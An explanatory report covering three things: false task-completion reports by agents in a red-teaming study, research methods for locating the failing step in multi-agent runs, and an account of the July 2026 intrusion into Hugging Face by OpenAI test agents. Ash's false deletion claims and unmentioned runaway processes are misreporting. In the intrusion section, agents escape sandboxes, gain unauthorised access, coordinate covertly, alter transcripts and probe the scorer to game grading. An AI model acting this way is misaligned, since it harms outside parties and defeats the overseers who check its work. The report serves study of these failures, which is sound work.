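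### When an agent's report contradicts the system

In Shapira and colleagues' study, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts, storage and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents, including one named Ash, used the model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The study documents individual failures and does not estimate how common they are. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the system showed otherwise.

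The clearest case began when a researcher who did not own Ash sent it a fictional password by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed further and confirmed twice, Ash reset the email program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then checked the online mailbox at Proton, the email provider, and found the message still there. The reset had only removed Ash's own access to the mailbox.

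The false report spread when Ash posted about the episode the next day on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Another agent listed Ash as an offender for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The study's discussion also states that Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", although the detailed account in the same study describes only a local reset. An investigator who relied on any of these descriptions without checking the mailbox would have misjudged the damage.

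Some reports were wrong because a word such as "deleted" was too vague. When one of the six named researchers demanded that an agent named Ash erase all record of them, Ash removed the names from its memory files and replied that "the record is gone". The names were still in the current session's context window, and another researcher noticed that Ash could still use them. Ash then correctly explained the difference between its saved memory and the current conversation, but by that point the explanation looked like an excuse. An investigator would need to find out which copy Ash had deleted.

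A report can also be accurate but leave out the damage. A researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and watch for it to become out of date. Ash started two background programs and announced "Setup Complete!" The programs were running, but Ash did not mention that nothing would ever stop them. Ash left them running even after correctly explaining, in answer to a question, that such programs waste resources.

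Agents also misdiagnosed themselves. An agent called Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly identified the mistake from the messages alone, so in this case an outside reading of the record was more accurate than the agent's own account.

A human made a similar mistake in an earlier incident. The owner saw two agents replying to each other, concluded that they were in an endless loop, and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

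Replies from another agent, Quinn, repeatedly broke off with "An unknown error occurred" on politically sensitive subjects, such as the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. When a researcher asked for help finding the error log, Quinn generated another summary of the research it had been discussing. Shapira and colleagues blame interference by the model's Chinese provider, Moonshot AI. The pattern of subjects supports this explanation, as does a sentence in Chinese declining to answer, which appeared just before one of the errors. But the researchers had only the deployment's side of the exchange, and the records that could confirm what stopped the replies would be on Moonshot's servers.

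## Can software find the step at which an agent's run went wrong?

An agent's transcript can run to dozens or hundreds of steps, and someone has to read it to find the mistake that caused the failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have therefore tried to get software to find the mistake, a task they call automated failure attribution.

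The software receives the transcript of a failed run as a series of steps, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ. Most of this research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. One might plan, another browse the web and a third write code, so the transcript also shows which agent took each step. Human annotators have already marked one step, *t*\*, as the decisive step, and the software has to name it. Researchers usually report two scores:

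step accuracy = the share of runs in which the software names step *t*\*

agent accuracy = the share of runs in which it names the agent that took step *t*\*

Programs usually identify the agent at fault more accurately than the step, because a run may involve only five agents but 50 steps. A program can pick the right agent and still pick a step 20 steps away from the mistake.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

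Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step by correction. A step qualifies if replacing its mistake with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, and the earliest such step gets the label. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it by inevitability, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails:

*t*\* = min { *t* : every continuation of *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ fails }.

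The definitions can pick different steps. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner asks for 12 helmets and a team of agents handles the order:

1. A planning agent passes on the request correctly.
2. A drafting agent writes an order for 120 helmets.
3. A checking agent, whose job is to compare the draft with the request, approves it.
4. A sending agent emails the order, as it does with everything the checker approves. The supplier does not accept cancellations.

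Step 2 is decisive under the correction definition, because a draft for 12 helmets would have gone through. Correcting step 3 would also have saved the run, but step 3 comes later. Step 3 is decisive under the inevitability definition, because until then the checker could still have rejected the draft. Both mistakes were necessary for the loss, so neither answer is wrong, but the first leads the shop to repair its drafting agent and the second its checking agent.

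Both definitions need interpretation. Zhang and colleagues' formal version assumes that the actions after the correction are also correct. Taken literally, it can label an early mistake from which the agents had already recovered. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run in Zhang and colleagues' data. The coordinating agent recovered from the labelled failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one, and the run became unrecoverable only after a later error about a file path. *AgentRx* therefore labels the first failure from which the agents did not recover.

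Random variation in a model's output makes the inevitability definition hard to apply, because a lucky recovery may remain possible until the order for 120 helmets has gone out. Chen and colleagues instead identify the component that was supposed to catch the error, and they label the step at which it could have caught it but didn't.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 labelled runs from 127 systems. Most of the systems were teams that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question. The remaining runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The agents had to answer questions that required browsing the web, reading files or using other tools.

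The researchers tried three ways of asking a language model to find the decisive step. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake. In binary search, it chooses which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeats the choice within that half until one step remains.

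The best methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases and the step where the run went wrong in 14.2%. On the hand-built system's runs, no method identified more than 8.77% of the steps. Chen and colleagues report that the all-at-once method identified between 12.5% and 13.5% of the steps, and that the step-by-step method did best.

These results were close to chance. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking steps at random from nearly the same runs was right 16.4% of the time for the algorithm-built teams and 5.8% for the hand-built team.

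Given simple prompts, newer models do much better than older ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five recent commercial models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the algorithm-built teams (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the hand-built one (39.3%). Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the hand-built system's runs but the right step in only 35.7%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so one run in the smaller set would change a score by 3.6 points, and small differences between models mean little.

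### Checking each step against rules

A model that reads a long transcript all at once can easily miss a small contradiction. Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, looks for contradictions before it asks for a verdict. It first converts the log to a standard format. A model then writes rules that the run should obey. Rules based on the tools' specifications and any written policy apply throughout the run. Others are based on the task and the steps so far.

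Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. Ordinary code runs the tests on structured data, such as whether a tool call includes a required field, and a model runs the tests that need interpretation. The system lists every violation with its evidence. A model then reads this list along with the transcript and picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. It can disregard a violation that is excusable in context.

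In Barke and colleagues' example, a shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that this number had to match the tool's reply, recounted the options and found a mismatch.

A rule that the bicycle shop's agent may delete only tables labelled "temporary" would catch the deletion of "customers", unless a clerk had mislabelled that table as temporary.

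Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improved step accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier work. This gain is relative, so a rise from 20% to 35% would count as a 75% improvement. They tested it on 170 failed runs, on tasks that included customer service, cloud maintenance, software development and web research.

### Following an error through the run

The step that looks worst is often not the one that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent tried to recover in its later steps, but those attempts also failed. A program that scores each step separately may pick one of these conspicuous failures and miss the click.

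*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by mapping how each step depends on earlier ones. The system links each tool request to its result and each delegated task to the agent that carried it out. A model adds links wherever a later step uses information from an earlier one. For long runs, the model works on one segment at a time, with summaries of the others.

The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it. Finally, it compares the suspicious steps by whether a correct action was possible at each one and whether that action would have prevented the failure.

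In one run, the system had to count how many films appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table with the needed information. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them, and counted the film just below it instead. At step 19, the system answered five, but the correct number was six. The map connects these steps 12 → 16 → 19. DeFA chose step 16, as the human annotators had, because the table at step 12 was right and the final answer only repeated the error.

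Deng and colleagues also compared DeFA with other methods, running all of them with the model GLM-5.2. They used Who&When and 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a later dataset built by deliberately inserting errors into runs.

| Method | Agent accuracy, Who&When | Step accuracy, Who&When | Step accuracy, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 69.0% |
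| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 80.3% |

ErrorProbe was the strongest of the other methods on Who&When, at 43.5%. DeFA's own developers ran the comparison, but its lead is probably real because it also came first on step accuracy with two other models. AgentRx clearly beat the simple prompts on Who&When but not on Who&When Pro.

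The higher scores on Who&When Pro do not mean that the problem is nearly solved, because the dataset is easier. Jin and colleagues found that random guesses were right 25.7% of the time on it, and some of its runs have more than one accepted answer. An inserted error may also stand out more than a natural one.

Much of DeFA's accuracy comes from its links showing how errors spread. When Deng and colleagues removed these links but kept the same candidate steps, step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In 16.8% of runs, the labelled step was missing from the candidates, so the last stage could not have found it. On the longest runs, with 33 to 130 steps, which a human reader would most like to delegate, DeFA named the right step only 17.2% of the time.

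### Training on failures with known causes

A program can also learn to find the faulty step from labelled examples, but human labels are expensive. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes two ways to produce labels automatically. The first corrects steps in a failed run until the run succeeds, which identifies a decisive error. The second inserts a fault into a successful run. If the run then fails, the inserted fault is the decisive error.

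The researchers collected more than 2,000 labelled runs in this way from six multi-agent frameworks. They used the runs to train a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. Jin and colleagues cite a reported step accuracy of 37.3% on the algorithm-built teams in Who&When and 20.7% on the hand-built one, but they could not test the model themselves because it is not public.

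Training works much better when the test resembles the training data. Jin and colleagues trained their own method, ReCast, on some runs from Who&When Pro, and it reached 91.4% on other runs from the same dataset. For Who&When, they trained it on a separate collection of 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs, and it scored 45.4% on the algorithm-built teams and 33.3% on the hand-built one. A company whose agent has just failed in a new way is closer to the second situation.

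### Reading a model's internal states

ReCast passes the transcript through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text) rather than asking it for an answer. Any open model can process the transcript, so ReCast does not need access to the agent's own model.

The method averages the hidden states over each step and keeps those from the layers that best separated decisive steps from others in training. It also measures how far each step is from the average step in successful runs. A small trained network then compares all the steps in the run and ranks them. On one set of runs from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the labelled step came first 35.7% of the time but was among the top five 78.0% of the time, so an investigator could start with those five steps instead of reading from the beginning.

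To study why small models answer so badly, Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the decisive step from a model's hidden states. On the algorithm-built teams, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model found the step in 47.6% of runs, while the model itself named the correct step in only 14.3% with the best prompt. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

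They then tried to close the gap by changing the model's computation. Some attention heads, the small components that determine which earlier text affects the output, tended to focus on the decisive step. They identified these heads, took a vote among them, and added the winning step to the signal of other heads that strongly influence the answer. This change, which they call grafting, raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 30.2%.

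The grafting result is good evidence that the model computes useful information that its answers do not reflect. The probe result is weaker evidence because the probe learned from labelled steps and the prompted model did not, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning what annotators tend to mark.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, works from a collection of failed runs without labelled steps, although the researchers used some labelled runs to choose its settings. It gives each step an error score by comparing the step's hidden states with those in the collection. It then uses the model's attention to pass evidence from suspicious later steps back to the earlier ones they relied on, so failed recovery attempts can count partly as evidence against the wrong click. With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP reached 47.6% on the algorithm-built teams in Who&When and 34.5%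 on the hand-built one.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Their score for an action *a* in situation *s* is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = β log [ π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*) ],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the action, π₀ is the earlier version's probability, and β is a positive constant. A low score means that training made the action less likely, which suggests that it was a poor choice. Oh and colleagues report that this came close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically for the task. But it needs both versions of a model, and most providers do not release the earlier one.

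### What fuller records and reruns add

Who&When includes the agents' outputs but not the full input each one received. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures cannot be attributed reliably without the missing input. If an agent uses the wrong date, for example, a reader needs to see its input to tell whether it misread the date or received the wrong one.

The TraceElephant benchmark is built from 220 failed runs of three systems. It records the complete input to every step, the agents' instructions and tools, and the design of each system. An agent that could search these records was then tested with and without some of the information to measure how its accuracy changed.

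| Evidence available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 66% | 30% |
| Full records and the ability to rerun | 67% | 33% |

The missing inputs mattered most for finding the exact step. OpenTelemetry's draft format leaves most of these records optional, so an operator who keeps the default settings may lose much of this benefit. Knowing the correct result also helped, raising step accuracy with full records from 26% to 30%.

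Even with full records, early mistakes were hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The software named the right step in 8% of runs when the mistake came in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it came in the last third. An early planning error may look sensible until something fails much later.

The rerun software proposed possible decisive steps, restarted the system from those points, and tested what happened when something changed. This is closer to the correction definition than the other methods, most of which only predict what a correction would have done. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes running the correction a requirement in its title. Chen and colleagues' gain of three points is modest, but their software mostly replayed single steps.

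Reruns are also harder outside a benchmark. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent cannot repeatedly send an email or delete a file to see what would have happened. An investigator needs a copy of the database, mail system or other service as it was before the incident, and must still compare many corrected runs with many uncorrected ones because the model's output varies.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

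To explain why the agent deleted the "customers" table, an investigator who has found the step where it happened may still need to find which passage in the context window led to the tool call. *TracLLM* (2025) calls this search "context traceback" and lists investigating prompt injections among its uses.

Removing a passage and measuring whether the model becomes less likely to produce the same output can show the passage's effect, except when two passages each suffice, as with the malicious line planted in two notes. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging a passage's effect over combinations of the others. If either note alone always causes the deletion, each receives a score of 1/2. But 50 passages have 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible combinations, so any practical method has to take shortcuts. *TracLLM* describes existing methods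 of this kind as inaccurate, computationally demanding or both, and presents a framework to improve them.

*AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each part of the input feeds into computing the output. The researchers report that it significantly outperformed the best earlier methods in their tests. Those tests do not measure how often it would be right about a tool call in a real deployment. The method also needs access to the attention weights, which excludes most commercial services unless an open model is used in place of the original.

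*LMLineage* (2026) traces an agent's output while the agent works. It is an add-on for OpenClaw that compares each sentence the agent produces with the web pages, instructions, memory and other text the agent received. It compares meaning as well as wording, so it can match a paraphrase or a translation, and it gives each match a confidence score. The matches would help an investigator find relevant evidence, but a passage can resemble an output without having caused it.

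*TRACE* (2026) uses a model to read the run backwards, starting from the difference between what the user expected and what the agent produced. The model works through tool results and reasoning to find the earliest point that is inconsistent with the expected result. This takes a single request, which makes it about 16 times cheaper than examining each point separately. The method relies heavily on the agent's reasoning to name the sources that shaped each decision. The reasoning can omit them, so the method could miss a hidden instruction that the agent followed without mentioning it.

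An investigator can check any of these leads by rerunning the step many times with and without the suspected passage. If the model is unchanged and the agent deletes "customers" in 90 of 100 runs with the supplier's note but in 2 of 100 without it, the note very probably caused the deletion.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the failures in these benchmarks are wrong answers or unfinished tasks, such as a miscounted list of films or an unfixed software bug. The methods' scores don't show how well they would find the cause of a deleted database or a leaked file. Researchers also usually collect runs that failed a test of the task, which can exclude harmful runs. An agent that answers correctly but leaks a password counts as a success.

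The scores also depend on each run having one decisive step. Barke and colleagues marked 295 separate failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, and 68% of those runs had at least two failures. Choosing the earliest failure, or the first unrecoverable one, gives the software a single target, but an investigator who fixes only that step may leave other faults in place.

Human annotators are not always sure where a run went wrong either. Zhang and colleagues' three experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled them by discussion. In Chen and colleagues' first round, agreement between annotators was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Barke and colleagues gave annotators a shared set of failure categories and report higher agreement, 0.89 on a similar scale, across 30 runs. A program may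 therefore sometimes be right when it disagrees with a label, and matching every label would mean repeating the annotators' mistakes.

For incident investigators, the software's most serious limitation is that it can only choose from the steps in the transcript. In the PocketOS case, it could have chosen the agent's search for a token or the deletion command, but not the token's access to the whole account, because somebody had granted that access before the run began. It also can't choose an approval rule that a company never introduced. When such a condition is the main cause, the software will still name one of the agent's steps, and a careless reader may take that as a finding of model error.

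Some newer work includes causes other than the agent's choices. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents 275 test runs, some without faults and others with one of ten types of fault, such as a corrupted tool result, a message sent to the wrong agent or a bypassed safety check. The software must identify the type of fault and its location. Barke and colleagues' categories include unclear requests from users, which accounted for a third of the failures in their customer service runs, and system failures, such as an unreachable service. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes another benchmark, AgentFail, that separates faults in an agent from faults in the workflow or the platform. These categories could help an investigator recognise a technical fault outside the model. The investigator still needs access records,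 policies and emails that are not in the transcript to find out who granted a permission or ignored a warning.

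## What did the investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion establish?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI then discovered that they were its own test agents and let three outside researchers examine the evidence. Each group had records that the others lacked. Their accounts agree on the main events but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

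### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The intruder had entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials, spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal data. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

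Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

The log showed what the intruder had done but not who was running it. Hugging Face noticed that the software resembled a harness for security research, which proved to be a good clue. The company did not know which model was involved, and wrongly suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a downloadable one without restrictions. It reported the intrusion to the police. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion on 20 July as one of the first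 documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. They ran in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report describing how it worked out what had happened.

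On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. They had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been storing in an account at another company.

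OpenAI reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its evidence. Each match alone might have had an innocent explanation, but together they left little doubt that OpenAI was responsible. Willison, who reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request.

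| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | – |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared server, rebuild it and resume testing | – |
| 8–9 July | Agents in new runs reach the internet | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Staff detect the intrusion and cut off access |
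| 16 July | – | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | The company asks whether its own data are affected | – |
| 19 July | A second tool alert leads staff to ExploitGym, and they begin stopping the runs | – |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and report them | Staff match the credentials to the intrusion |
| 21 July | The company discloses its role | – |

The incident was both an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and a failed OpenAI evaluation, in which a test of hacking ability turned into real hacking. The agents gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems, which fits the standard definition of an attack, although nobody at OpenAI intended one. Hugging Face had to close the entry points and replace its credentials regardless of who was behind the intrusion.

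By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Six days on site

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the outside researchers' findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

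OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To estimate how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. The investigators traced three of these to an agent in their set, and OpenAI later traced six. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

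OpenAI then used a simple text search to find every agent that had accessed the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. When the investigators repeated their check, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and nearly all of the rest to a particular agent. Their published findings rest mostly on this fuller set. If they had stopped after the first visit, their findings would have covered only a minority of the events, and they would not have known which ones.

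The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a message board on a shared server. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but without its usual safeguards. The investigators also found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the examined transcripts, but OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed reached the logs its graders or monitors use.

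### What the agents were after

Hugging Face inferred from about 17,600 recovered actions that the agents were trying to cheat on their test by stealing its solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this inference from the summary of a longer technical timeline. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

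In ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the agents could not do this because their specified flaw could not be used to break in. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything.

The agents did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. Much of the activity on the board was then aimed at getting past this check. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

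The agents broke into another company partly to get around such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test had none. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. These counts are limited evidence of the agents' motives because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully and the categories overlap, since an agent might want old transcripts in order to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear plan and were hoping to find something useful.

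The better argument that the agents were interested in the scorer is that agents who already had the flags kept going, which a search for answers doesn't explain. Hugging Face could hardly have reached this conclusion from its own log, because an agent looking for solutions and one looking for scoring records would open many of the same private datasets. The investigators could tell the two apart only because OpenAI gave them the full reasoning traces.

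### Would it have happened anyway?

The reports describe several conditions that contributed to the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun the agents with one condition removed at a time, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. The answers below are therefore judgements based on the records, some much firmer than others.

The impossible tasks were probably necessary. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898, or 22%, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one came up about 47 times as often as the others:

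(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of this may be due to time spent, since agents work longest on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. But an agent that can solve its task also has much less reason to look for a way around it. Repairing ExploitGym would not have removed the underlying habit, because agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, during training, when a task required a file they couldn't reach.

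The agents met on Artifactory, a server program that supplies software packages. OpenAI let agents install packages from it so that they would not need internet access. Agents in different sandboxes all shared it, and it was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. The agents needed some route to the internet to reach Hugging Face, and Artifactory became their main one through a previously unknown flaw.

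It is harder to say whether the agents needed to meet on the board. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have managed alone. However, a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way to make the company's servers disclose internal data. It was looking for credentials because another agent had asked for them on the board. An isolated agent might have had the same idea, but there would have been far fewer attempts and no other agent to build on its discovery.

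OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because the test is meant to measure a model's full ability. Leaving them on would very probably have prevented the attack, but it would also have prevented the test. Other safeguards might have made the test safe without blocking it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, although it was testing its own product. Even that reduction would not necessarily have been enough, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and several might still have attacked.

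Better monitoring might have stopped the attack in time. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and not on research runs. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing. But an alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run, and somebody had decided against stopping it two weeks before the intrusion.

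### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before. They kept it until 4 July, when the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, built a replacement, and closed the flaw that had given the agents control. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents in the new runs still shared one server, and some were on the internet within a day.

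Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to delay those runs until it had properly separated the agents. Its decision to resume testing therefore matters more than its decision not to stop the run.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although its responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. This is the best evidence of weak governance in the case. A pause was feasible, since OpenAI did pause some evaluations in early July. A longer pause, with the agents kept apart afterwards, would very likely have prevented this particular attack. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals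 could have triggered an earlier response.

### The models' own choices

None of these conditions required an agent to attack Hugging Face. The instructions limited each agent to using the specified flaw. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning traces that the attack was outside their task. One did so and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. Among the few that held back, one identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

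A single refusal made no difference because hundreds of other agents carried on, just as changing one vote would not change the result of Chockler and Halpern's 11–0 election. But the agents were less independent than voters, since about 95% of them were copies of one model. If that model had been disposed to refuse, nearly all of the attackers would have been absent. On that reading, the intrusion depended on the model's disposition but not on most of the agents' individual choices.

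The disposition came partly from training. OpenAI found cases in which agents had exploited their surroundings to complete a training task and been rewarded, and this behaviour became more common over at least one training run. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. It is fair to call what the agents did "model error", but preventing a repeat requires examining how OpenAI rewarded the model.

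The messages on the board complicate the label further. Of the 100 agents in the motive sample, 25 referred to an assignment from another agent or to a division of labour. Like a prompt injection, those requests came from a sender with no authority over the agent, but the sender was usually another copy of the same model. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have complied because they were trained to collaborate, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue this.

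The intrusion also depended on weaknesses at Hugging Face. The agents used credentials that its users had left exposed online and flaws in its dataset processing, which the company has since fixed. Without those flaws, the agents would still have reached the internet, but probably not the company's internal systems that weekend.

### A rare accident or an ordinary lapse?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The evidence supports all three. These factors explain why the agents misbehaved, and OpenAI covers the failures of containment and monitoring elsewhere in its report.

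The word "rare" is harder to defend. Agents in an ExploitGym run took over the same server in June. OpenAI rebuilt it, and new agents escaped within a day of the restart. On 19 July, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them running on a different internal model. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Such behaviour may be rare across everything OpenAI runs, but it was not rare in this test with these models, and it was not entirely unexpected after 27 June.

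SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating anything that executes code, using short-lived credentials with little access, and monitoring machine accounts. On this view, the intruder used familiar techniques, though its speed and autonomy were new. OpenAI accepts much of this, and its list of repairs begins with isolation and network controls.

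The security reading explains how the agents got out and into Hugging Face's servers, but only OpenAI's account explains why agents with a software exercise to complete went looking for another company's servers. The security reading is probably the safer guide to preventing another intrusion, because it doesn't depend on predicting which combination of events will make a model misbehave.

### What the outside inquiry could not settle

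OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The questions covered the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment. They did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training, or how OpenAI handled the incident.

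There is therefore strong outside evidence of what the agents did, but little of what people at OpenAI did. The account of the June alert, the restart and the missing monitors comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. OpenAI says it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. Its admissions about June are fairly credible because they reflect badly on the company, but its claims about what its current safeguards would have caught deserve more caution.

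Some records were missing or uncertain. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them delete entries. The investigators think this is unlikely to have mattered but cannot rule it out. Many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators also could not find out why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out the next day, so nobody knows how far it would have gone.

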